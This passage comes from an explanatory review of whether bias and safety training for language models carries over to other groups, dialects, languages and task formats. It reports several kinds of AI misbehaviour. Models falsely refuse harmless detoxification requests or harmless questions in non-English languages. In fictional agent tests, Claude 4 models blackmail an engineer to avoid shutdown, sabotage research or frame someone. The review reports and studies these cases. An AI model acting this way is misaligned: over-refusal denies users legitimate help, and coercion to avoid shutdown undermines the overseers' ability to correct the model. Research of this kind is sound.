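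| Age | +1.9 | +6.4 | +8.4 |
| Nationality | +4.2 | +3.3 | +3.1 |
| Transgender people | +4.4 | +3.9 | +0.7 |
| Religion | +0.9 | +2.4 | +2.8 |
| Socioeconomic status | +0.9 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Disability | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | −5.6 | −0.2 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |

Two of the Qwen figures here differ from the published ones. The paper reports changes of +13.7 for transgender people and −2.1 for sexual orientation, but the starting scores behind these changes do not fit its overall averages. The figures here follow from those averages and fit the reported p-values, which indicate no significant change in either category.

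The decline for physical appearance is significant in all three models, and Llama's declines for disability and sexual orientation are significant too. Llama's 14.3-point fall on physical appearance is about 113 more wrong answers out of 788. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss these declines, because accuracy on the disambiguated questions about physical appearance rose by 25.1 points in Mistral, 20.3 in Llama and 8.8 in Qwen.

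Together, the two changes suggest that the models became more likely to name a person. Before training, they often chose "not answerable" or another wrong option even when the context settled the question. Half of the training examples rewarded naming the right person, and on questions about appearance the models may have learned to name someone even when the context did not settle the answer. This would make them less cautious, but not necessarily more prejudiced. Naming anyone on an ambiguous question counts as a mistake, whether or not the choice follows the stereotype, so the accuracy figures do not show how often the models chose the stereotyped answer.

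Llama's accuracy on ambiguous race questions rose by 11.6 points, although race was not in the training data. This could mean that the model has a shared internal feature for stereotypes about different groups, as in the two-weight example when *c* is positive. But all the questions come from BBQ and have the same structure, so the model could also have learned to choose "not answerable" unless the context supplies the answer. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate learning about content from learning about format. To show real transfer, bias would have to fall on a different kind of task, such as writing job references.

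### Side effects of other debiasing methods

Chand and colleagues tested four debiasing techniques for side effects on ten models. None of the techniques uses human feedback. Two remove a "bias direction" from the model's internal activations, one edits its parameters, and one adds an instruction to the prompt. The researchers used each technique against gender, race, religion and profession bias in turn, and tested each of the 160 resulting interventions on all four StereoSet categories.

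Their main measure combines fairness with the ability to recognise a sensible sentence:

$$\text{combined score} = L \times \frac{\min(S,\, 100 - S)}{50}$$

*L* is the percentage of items in which the model ranks a meaningful continuation above an irrelevant one, and *S* is the percentage in which it ranks the stereotype above its opposite. A perfect model has an *L* of 100 and an *S* of 50, so it scores 100.

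The combined score improved significantly for the targeted category in only 20.6% of cases. It got significantly worse for the other categories in 31.5% of cases. Targeting race, for example, lowered the score for race by an average of 1.7 points and the score for professions by 3.2.

The combined score can fall without any increase in prejudice. A model with an *L* of 90 and an *S* of 60 scores 72. If a technique completely removed the preference for stereotypes but lowered *L* to 70, the score would fall to 70. Some of the damage in this study was to the models' general language ability, and smaller models tended to lose more of it. The religion results are unstable because they depend on 78 items, so one changed answer moves *S* by 1.3 points.

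Chand and colleagues explain the side effects by the way models represent groups. If a model's concepts of race, religion and profession overlap, changing one will disturb the others. The same overlap would let good effects spread, and some did. The study therefore supports the idea that models share features between groups, but shows that developers cannot assume the sharing will help. How far this applies to feedback training is uncertain, because raters' comparisons change a model differently from removing a direction from its activations.

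### Refusing harmless text because it mentions a group

A model that has learned to decline hateful requests may also decline harmless ones that contain the same words. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested this by asking nine models to remove the toxicity from posts in three English datasets while keeping the meaning. The request is harmless even though the posts are offensive, so a refusal is a mistake. The researchers also counted answers that did the task but added unnecessary moral advice.

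Another language model, Phi-4, labelled the answers, and people checked a sample. False refusal rates ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B on one dataset to 32.5% for Mixtral on another. Rates were highest on HateXplain, the dataset with the most words for social groups. Swearing seems to have mattered less, since only about 20% of the refused HateXplain posts contained any.

To find out which groups the refusals affected, Im and colleagues compared each category's share of the refusals with its share of the original posts:

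$$R_c = \frac{\text{share of false refusals that mention category } c}{\text{share of all posts that mention category } c}$$

A ratio of 1 means that a topic's share of the refused posts equals its share of all posts. If 10% of all posts mention nationality and 16.3% of the refused posts do, the ratio is 1.63. The averages over the nine models and three datasets were as follows.

| Category | Ratio |
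|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Disability | 0.99 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

The figures for race, sexual orientation, culture and social class fell between 1.16 and 1.30. Someone who wants to clean up abuse aimed at a nationality or a religion is therefore more likely to be refused than someone who wants to clean up abuse about gender. However, the comparison does not control for how severe the posts were. Refused posts were generally more toxic than average, so part of the difference could be because posts about nationality are more extreme.

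The refusal rates fit two opposite explanations for the low ratio for gender. Developers may have trained the models on so many examples about gender that the models learned to distinguish a hateful request from a harmless one that quotes hate, which would make refusals a sign of too little feedback about a group. Or safety training may have concentrated on nationality, religion and politics, and made the models more likely to refuse prompts containing words about those topics. In that case, refusals would come from too much feedback of one kind.

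Newer models may make this mistake less often. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats. But the overall rate can fall while the remaining refusals still concentrate on a few groups, so developers would need to report rates for each group to show that all of them benefited.

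## Whether a fix carries over to dialects, languages and tasks it was not trained on

The most direct way to measure transfer is to train a model on one kind of input and test it on another. Languages are convenient for this because researchers can check training data for Korean much more easily than for African American English (AAE). The coverage theorem of Li, Yi and colleagues gives no guarantee for features missing from the training data, so researchers have to test those cases experimentally.

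### English training and toxicity in 17 languages

Ryan and colleagues found that alignment improved supposedly English models in most of the other languages they tested, but some of the training data was not in English. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) avoided this problem by using only English comparisons. They trained six models with DPO on 24,576 prompts, each with a non-toxic continuation as the chosen answer and a toxic one as the rejected.

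They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts designed to draw out toxic text in 17 languages. Some prompts were professionally translated from English, and others were meant to draw out toxicity specific to one culture. For each prompt, a model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and an automatic classifier scored them. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

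| Model | Parameters that training could change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | All | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | All | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Under 2% | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Under 2% | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Under 2% | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | Under 2% | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained only small add-on components for them. Even Llama 2 and Llama 3, whose pretraining text was mostly English, became much less toxic in other languages.

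To find out why, Li, Yong and Bach examined the neurons in mGPT. Each of the model's 196,608 neurons responds to some pattern in the text and then makes certain words more likely. The researchers trained a simple classifier on English comments to find the direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to toxicity, then picked the 100 neurons whose output matched it best. Thirty-six of these were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Several made words with related meanings more likely in many languages. One promoted words for sex in English, Spanish, Russian and other languages.

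Turning down these 36 neurons by hand, without any training, cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO had also reduced their activity in every language. The English comparisons weakened a feature that the other languages also used, like the shared feature in the two-weight example.

Toxicity fell most in Spanish, German and other languages related to English. It fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which were also the languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Li, Yong and Bach also measured how accurately they could match sentences in each language to their English translations by comparing the model's internal states. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the fall in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages.

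By this measure, a fix should carry over well to AAE, since Yang found that matching AAE and SAE texts have very similar representations. But reducing prejudice against AAE speakers requires a different change from reducing toxicity. A neuron that promotes obscene words is active whenever a toxic sentence is coming, whatever the language. A model may rate a job applicant lower for writing in AAE without ever coming close to producing such a word. Li, Yong and Bach did not measure stereotypes or check separately whether culture-specific toxicity had fallen.

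One of the 36 toxic neurons they list mainly promoted words for women and girls in several languages. If training suppresses a neuron like that, the model may produce less sexually abusive text but also become less likely to write about women at all.

Whether English training helps in other languages depends on the task. Li, Yong and Bach report that Wu and colleagues found that RLHF with English reward models transferred to summaries in other languages, whereas preference tuning on mostly English data had made models worse at answering questions in other languages. A reward model may be able to score summaries accurately in any language that its underlying language model handles well. Mire and colleagues' results for AAE are consistent with this, because most of their reward models remained fairly accurate on the translated items.

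### Refusals in other languages

Models refuse harmful requests less reliably in some low-resource languages, those with little text available for training. Refusal training can also make models refuse harmless requests. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured how it affects harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

They compared four released chat models with copies whose parameters another developer had edited to remove the tendency to refuse. A language model judged which version gave the more helpful answer in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The "safety cost" in each language is the edited copy's win rate, so 50% means the two versions were equally helpful.

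| Model | Safety cost in English | Average difference in other languages | Same, for answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | +0.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | +10.9 points | +8.0 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | +19.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | −10.3 points | −5.9 points |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety consistently has greater drawbacks for people who use languages other than English, but the table supports this only for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. Even for those two, the judge on average preferred the original model more often than the edited copy in every language, though by a smaller margin outside English. Part of that margin may come from damage done by the editing, which lowered Gemma 3's score on ordinary tests by about 4 points.

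On the hardest set of harmless prompts, Gemma 3 refused 22% in English and between 33% and 53% in the other five languages, while the edited copy refused none. On dangerous requests, Gemma's rate of unsafe answers was similarly low in all six languages, between 3.5% and 8.3%. Refusal training had therefore carried over to the other languages, but Gemma was worse at recognising harmless requests in them. In bias training, the equivalent would be a model that avoids insulting Dalits in Hindi but also refuses to explain what caste discrimination is.

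Transfer may not fully explain these figures, because the developers' safety data is private and may have included several languages. To control the data, Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the Qwen3 8B base model on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy also received 20,000 English safety examples, and the other 20,000 ordinary instructions in all six languages. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. They left out Korean because the small models wrote it badly.

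Yoon and colleagues infer that the English safety training was less active in the other languages. That would explain a loss rate near 50%, but not rates around 42%, which mean that the safety examples made answers in those languages more helpful. The safety examples may have contained better-written answers than the ordinary instructions did. Because this comparison used only harmless prompts, it also doesn't show whether the English safety training protected speakers of other languages.

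### Gender in stories in eight languages

Stereotypes in longer texts can also differ between languages. Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BIASEDTALES-ML*, had three open models write about 350,000 bedtime stories in eight languages. Each prompt described a parent's nationality, religion and social class, and said whether the story was for a boy, a girl or simply a child. Another language model listed the adjectives that described the main character. For each category of adjective *C*, the researchers calculated

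$$S_C = \ln\!\left(\frac{P(C \mid \text{boy})}{P(C \mid \text{girl})}\right)$$

A positive score means the category is more common in stories for boys. If words about intelligence made up 6% of the adjectives for boys and 4% for girls, the score would be ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

Both 8-billion-parameter models used words about warmth and relationships more often in stories for girls, in every language tested. Other patterns varied by model and language. Qwen3 8B associated intelligence more with boys, particularly in Arabic and Russian. Llama 3.1 8B associated initiative and action more with boys, with larger gaps in Japanese and Spanish.

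The researchers then compared each model's full set of scores across languages. Qwen3's scores were similar in most pairs of languages, but Llama's English scores had little similarity to those in several other languages, and some of the similarities were negative. A developer who tested Llama only in English would therefore get a poor idea of the gender patterns in its stories in other languages. The Swahili results are the least certain, because only 31% of the stories that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for Swahili prompts passed an automatic check that they were in Swahili.

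Ouyang, Luo and colleagues tested only finished models, so the differences between languages may date from pretraining.

### Training a model to score two dialects equally

For dialect, the most relevant experiment is the one in which Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give AAE tweets the scores it gave their SAE versions. Before the training, they measured the bias of Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini on 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, arranged as six pairs of opposites:

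- intelligence and stupidity
- calmness and aggression
- sophistication and unsophistication
- politeness and rudeness
- articulation and incoherence
- determination and laziness

The models rated the tweets either one at a time or with both versions side by side, as an employer's software might compare two applicants. In each format, the researchers tested prompts with and without the name of the dialect. They repeated every rating five times and kept the most common score.

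All three models favoured SAE when they rated tweets one at a time, but most effects were small or moderate. Cohen's *d* was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation and below 0.2 for determination. The gaps grew for most traits when the models saw both versions of a tweet. In DeepSeek-V3 they grew by 52% on average, and every trait except determination then had a large gap.

Part of this increase may come from the task. Two tweets with the same content differ in little besides dialect, so a model that tends to score them differently can base the difference on little else. Real applicants differ in many other ways, so dialect could have a smaller effect on their ranking.

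Naming the dialect worsened the bias in side-by-side comparisons for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, but slightly reduced it for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when the models rated tweets one at a time. As in the tests on German dialects, a label did not reliably make the models more cautious.

Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 80% of the pairs, or about 1,600, and set aside 10% for testing. When the trained model rated new tweets one at a time, the effect size fell for about half of the traits. When it rated them side by side, the effect size fell for four traits and rose for eight.

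The training had a mixed effect on new tweets and mostly failed to carry over to a new format, even though the dialect, the traits and the kind of text stayed the same. The experiment included no other dialect, so it does not show whether AAE examples would help someone who writes in Appalachian English or Singlish.

Cohen's *d* may make the results look worse than they are. It divides the average gap between scores by the standard deviation of the gaps, and training a model to give equal scores shrinks both. Suppose the average gap falls from 0.2 to 0.1 points while the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The effect size then rises from 0.4 to 0.5, although the average gap has halved. Reporting the average gap in points as well would show how often this happened.

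Instructing the model to rate both dialects fairly also reduced the side-by-side bias, and sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, although the results varied with the wording and between runs. The model was therefore able to compare the tweets more fairly, but fine-tuning did not make it do so by default.

A preliminary experiment posted on an online forum tested whether the effects of harmful training in one dialect carry over to another. It used a version of Qwen2.5 14B that had been trained to give bad medical advice in SAE and, as a result, also misbehaved on unrelated questions. On most of the test questions, this version misbehaved less when the question was in AAE, whereas the original model had treated the two dialects almost identically. The author then trained another copy on bad answers to AAE requests and good answers to SAE ones, and this copy behaved considerably worse towards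 AAE writers.

The evidence is thin because the author used one family of models, a small set of questions and AAE versions written by a language model. If the result holds up, training in SAE may have a weaker effect in AAE. That would limit the harm from bad training, but it could also reduce the benefit of good training.

### Human comparisons and unfamiliar tasks

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues tested whether RLHF prepares a model for unfamiliar inputs better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. They trained one version of Llama 7B to summarise Reddit posts with SFT alone, and another with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. They then had both versions summarise news articles and used GPT-4 to judge the results against reference summaries.

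The RLHF version did better on both kinds of text, but both versions lost about the same amount in the move from Reddit to news, so RLHF did not make the model adapt any better. The reward model's accuracy held up well, falling only from 75.8% to 71.6%. The problem may be even smaller than this drop suggests, because people also agree less with one another about which news summary is better.

Kirk and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to follow instructions. The RLHF version was again trained using human comparisons. On instructions drawn from a range of other datasets, the performance of the SFT and RLHF versions declined by similar amounts. On instructions with several steps that build on one another, the RLHF version's performance declined much less. This suggests that RLHF has an advantage when inputs differ greatly from the training data, but the evidence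 for a clear advantage comes from a single test set.

None of these tests measured bias. A model can write better summaries of unfamiliar articles and still describe people in them unfairly. The reward model's accuracy on news is somewhat more relevant, because it shows that a model trained on human comparisons can remain useful on a new subject. But raters looked for much the same qualities in both kinds of summary, whereas noticing dialect prejudice requires them to look for something new.

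RLHF also made the summaries less varied, both for the same post and, to a lesser extent, across different posts. Kirk and colleagues take the drop across posts as evidence that such models tend to write in one style whatever the input. That tendency could carry both a respectful tone and unnecessary refusals over to subjects that raters never saw.

### From chat to tool use

Anthropic has described a case in which human feedback training did not carry over to a new kind of task. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why the company's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In these tests the model works as an agent, using software tools to act on its own.

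Nearly all the data Anthropic used to train Claude 4 to behave harmlessly was ordinary chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this had been enough for chatbots but not for agents. They think that in situations the training had not covered, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AI systems that turn on people. One of the tests supports this, because Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

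This explanation is close to the one Hofmann and colleagues give for dialect prejudice, but Anthropic's researchers could test theirs by changing the training. They added descriptions of tools to the existing chat exercises and made the accompanying instructions more varied. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools did not help to answer them. Misbehaviour in the agent tests still fell substantially, so part of what had been missing was the format, not the moral content.

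The team then compared several sets of examples, mostly using supervised fine-tuning. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
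| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More dilemmas with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour in nearly identical situations helped surprisingly little. Choosing those examples with the preference model (Anthropic's term for the reward model in its RLHF) worked even worse than choosing them with a language model as judge. Kutasov and colleagues believe the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in this setting, so it seems to have had the same gap as the model it trained.

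The advice examples were the least like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. But they matched the best result with a small fraction of the text, and the model trained on them did best on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas lowered the test scores but did not improve the audit results as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

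Kutasov and colleagues attribute the success of the advice examples to the reasons they contain. The quality of the answers clearly mattered, because the misbehaviour rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. But rewriting may have changed the answers' tone, care and detail as well as their reasoning, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

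Before any chat training, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. What a model learns from examples can therefore depend on how it already interprets them.

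Nobody in these studies applied the lesson about teaching reasons to dialect, but it may explain the mixed results of Kondapally and colleagues. Their training targets were scores alone, with no explanation of why dialect should not matter. They acknowledge that matching scores may produce only superficial alignment. Training on examples in which the model explains that grammar does not indicate a person's intelligence might carry over better to side-by-side comparisons.

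### Conditions for transfer

Transfer was strongest where the model already represented the new inputs much like the training inputs, and where the harm was visible in the words themselves. Toxic text in Spanish meets both conditions. Covert bias against African American English (AAE) meets the first better than the second. The model may understand a tweet in both AAE and standard English, but the unfair part of its response is a score of 2 that should have been a 3.

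The format of the task also mattered. Training Llama to score tweets one at a time did not carry over to comparing them, and training Claude on chat did not carry over to using tools, although including irrelevant tool descriptions helped. If a developer gathers comparisons about dialect in only one format, such as answers to a user's question, the result may not hold when a company uses the model to rank job applications.

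Few of these experiments used human feedback in the strict sense, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Source of the training signal | Change between training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Yong and Bach | Pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, with DPO | English to other languages |
| Yoon and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | English safety examples, with SFT | English to other languages |
| Kondapally and colleagues | The model's own scores for SAE tweets, with SFT | One tweet to two side by side |
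| Kirk and colleagues | Human comparisons, with RLHF | New subjects and harder instructions |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Mostly text written by Claude, with SFT | Advice in chat to actions with tools |

The training method may matter less than the examples, since Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. But human raters can miss bias, a weakness that most of the other signals avoid. Li, Yong and Bach could rely on the chosen text being the less toxic one, whereas if a rater overlooks a condescending answer, the model learns no correction that could carry over. The only experiment in the table that relied on human comparisons throughout did not measure bias. None of the five trained a model on raters' judgements about named groups and then tested how it treated speakers of a dialect the raters had not seen.

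## Attempts to widen what the feedback covers

A developer can try to bring more groups, topics and dialects into the feedback itself rather than rely on transfer. A developer can also change the model directly, for example by steering it to attend to race or training it to score paired tweets equally. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that adjusting a model's internal activations shifted its preference for Standard American English more than prompting or light fine-tuning did. Direct changes only work on a bias that somebody has already found, while wider feedback might also catch biases that nobody was looking for.

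### Recruiting a wider range of raters

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants included samples meant to match the census in Britain and the United States. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects they chose, and scored up to four answers to each opening message. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released a larger dataset, Community Alignment. Its raters, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, picked the best of four answers.

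| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |

A wider pool of raters brings in other subjects. In PRISM, women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

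The choice of raters also affects who benefits. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues simulated panels of participants, each of which picked one of the 21 models for everybody. The models picked by panels of 100 white Americans seemed to suit the US population slightly better on average than those picked by panels of 100 representative Americans, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panels. But the all-white panels' picks suited non-white people worse.

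Neither dataset was designed to cover dialects. PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Community Alignment has subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by dialect. A sample of 300 Americans that matches the census contains about 40 Black people. Some of them will not speak AAE, and others may switch to SAE when they type to a chatbot.

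New raters also can't express a preference if all the answers they see are alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model writes four secular replies, raters can't show which kind they prefer.

The researchers asked 21 models everyday questions and checked whether each set of four answers included one that reflected traditional values. On average, only 15% of the sets did. The share rose to 60% when they told a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They then trained Llama models to favour particular values, with GPT-4o choosing the preferred answers. Fine-tuning on ordinary answer sets barely worked, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied answers, the trained model beat the original in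 about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged the results, so some of the improvement may come from learning GPT-4o's idea of each value, but that applies equally to both kinds of answer set.

The instruction named no values, so a general request for variety can bring out differences the developer never listed. Such a request might not produce answers that differ in how they treat an AAE writer, and nobody has tested this. Neither project shows that its data make a model fairer to dialects or social groups. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues compared existing models, and Zhang and colleagues tested only whether training could move a model towards a chosen value.

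### Written principles and an AI judge

Anthropic's method in *Constitutional AI* reaches more prompts by replacing raters with a language model for judgements about harm. The method has two stages:

1. A model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its own answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches a new model to give the rewritten answers.
2. The new model writes two answers to each prompt. A judge model reads them with one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and gives a probability that each answer is the better one. These probabilities train the reward model.

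People had written 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and a language model wrote another 140,335 from examples. This gave 182,831 comparisons about harm with no human labels, about four times as many as Anthropic's raters had produced by red-teaming. For reinforcement learning, the researchers added 491,142 more machine-written provocative prompts. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as less harmful than one trained on human feedback, and it almost never gave an evasive answer.

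A principle such as "do not judge people by their dialect" could in theory apply to all of those prompts. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested a single, broader principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They concluded that general and specific principles are both useful, but they focused mainly on behaviour such as a stated desire for power.

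The prompts still limit where the judge can apply the principles. A model that writes new prompts from human examples will probably stay close to the subjects and dialect of those examples. If none of the prompts is in African American English (AAE), the judge never applies the principles to that dialect.

The judge may also share the bias it is supposed to correct. Mire and colleagues found that reward models are less accurate on AAE, and these models start from the same kind of language model as the judge. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested language models that compare two answers. The models judged answers in European languages more accurately than answers in African ones, and when the two answers were in different languages, they favoured the more widely used language. Unfamiliarity with the text explained only part of this. The study compared languages, so the size of the effect for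 dialects is unknown.

Like a human rater, an AI judge can easily miss dialect bias in a single answer. Showing it the matching SAE version as well might not help, because Kondapally and colleagues found larger gaps in side-by-side ratings. They also found that a model could give both versions the same score but be more confident about the SAE one. Anthropic's basic method trains the reward model on the judge's probabilities, so a difference in confidence could enter the training data even when the judge's choices look fair.

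### Objectives that protect the worst-served group

Adding raters from a small group changes little if training averages everyone's choices into one reward. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) calls this a failure of the objective itself, based on experiments with controlled data. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by having GPT-4 imitate two groups of raters with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first was 72%.

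Their remedy is to learn a separate reward *r_g* for each group *g* and train the model to raise the lowest one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

This objective differs from the usual one only in using the lowest value across groups instead of the average. Suppose one answer is worth 1.0 to a majority of 90% and 0.2 to the minority, and another is worth 0.7 to the majority and 0.6 to the minority. Ignoring the penalty for drifting from the starting model, ordinary training favours the first answer, because its average is 0.92 and the second's is 0.69. The new objective favours the second, because its lowest value is 0.6 instead of 0.2.

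Chakraborty and colleagues compared the two objectives with both groups equally represented. The trained model's win rate against the original rose from 52% to 60% by one group's standards and from 56% to 57.5% by the other's. The test used only 50 prompts, so the larger gain is about four prompts.

The method works less well for small groups, which need it most. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that a minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it came close to parity. The error in a group's reward is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its number of comparisons. If AAE speakers supplied 0.12% of 300,000 comparisons, or 360, the bound on the error in their reward would be about 29 times as large as for everyone else. Mukherjee and colleagues reduce the problem by learning shared features from the whole dataset and only the weights on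 those features from each group's data. This raised win rates by up to 20%. It cannot help with a feature that matters only to the small group, because the rest of the data contain no information about it.

All these methods require data on who belongs to which group, and preference datasets seldom record what dialect a rater speaks. Race is a poor substitute, because many Black Americans do not speak AAE and those who do may use it only in some settings. A detector could label the prompts instead, but the one Kou and colleagues used mislabelled most of the examples they checked.

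Chakraborty and colleagues propose an algorithm that sorts raters into groups without needing group labels. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats. It sorted the simulated raters correctly within four rounds, but those raters had clearly different tastes. AAE speakers may agree with other raters about most answers and differ only on the rare prompts where dialect matters, which would give the algorithm little to sort by.

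Even with labels, it is hard to identify the worst-served group, because comparisons do not fix the overall level of a group's scores and the group that appears lowest can be arbitrary. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this problem with a version of DPO that gives more weight to groups whose choices the model predicts badly. This improved results for the worst-served groups on survey data about global opinions, though the researchers warn that it may lower average performance. The groups can also be topics, which are much easier to label than dialects. For example, a developer could make caste a group by searching the prompts for mentions of it.

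The newest method lets the model answer different groups differently. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a guarantee that holds for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. They measure the benefit a group would get from its best fixed mix of answers, divided by the benefit it actually gets. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the ratio for the worst-served group was 1.08, against 1.28 for a method that ignored groups. The amount of data needed still grows as the smallest group shrinks. The system must also know each user's groups when it answers, for example from account settings or stored memories. For dialect, the system would have to keep a label that made a model's judgements more biased in some of the tests by Kondapally and colleagues.

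### How removing one bias can strengthen another

A developer who finds that a reward model favours SAE might correct its scores directly. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that such a correction can move the problem somewhere else. Their example is length, since reward models tend to favour long answers. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score:

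$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{100}$$

They ran the training four times at each of *λ* = 0, 4 and 8. The table compares the runs with no penalty (*λ* = 0) to those with the strongest penalty (*λ* = 8).

| Measure | *λ* = 0 | *λ* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
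| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that and the length would have called the correction a success. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, which shows that the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedging adds words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so training under a length penalty removes the hedges first. A penalty this strong could also remove useful content from the answers, which may account for part of the fall in trivia accuracy. The experiment used one small model and did not measure social bias.

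The researchers also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it or went too far. The trained model depends on both the starting model and the reward, and a fixed test set contains no information about the starting model. In their proof, four starting models share the same reward model, correction and test results, but training leads to four different outcomes, from a clean success to a lower true reward.

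They then examined 30 published corrections, and none provided enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. Twelve reported that the trained model had improved, but not whether its other biases had changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend applying the corrected reward to at least two different starting models, either by training them with it or by having them write many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Researchers should then measure other biases as well as the one they targeted.

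A correction for dialect could fail in the same way. A developer might adjust a reward model until AAE and SAE versions of the same answers score equally on a test set. If the reward model still favours formal wording, training could make the language model more formal, and AAE speakers would benefit little.

### A worked audit for dialect and topic coverage

Suppose a developer adds comparisons about job applications in African American English (AAE) to the preference data. To measure how far the benefit extends, an audit should test the model before and after this training, on four combinations of dialect and topic.

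| Dialect | Topic | What an improvement would show |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | Job applications | The model learned from the new comparisons |
| AAE | Renting a flat | The benefit reaches a new topic |
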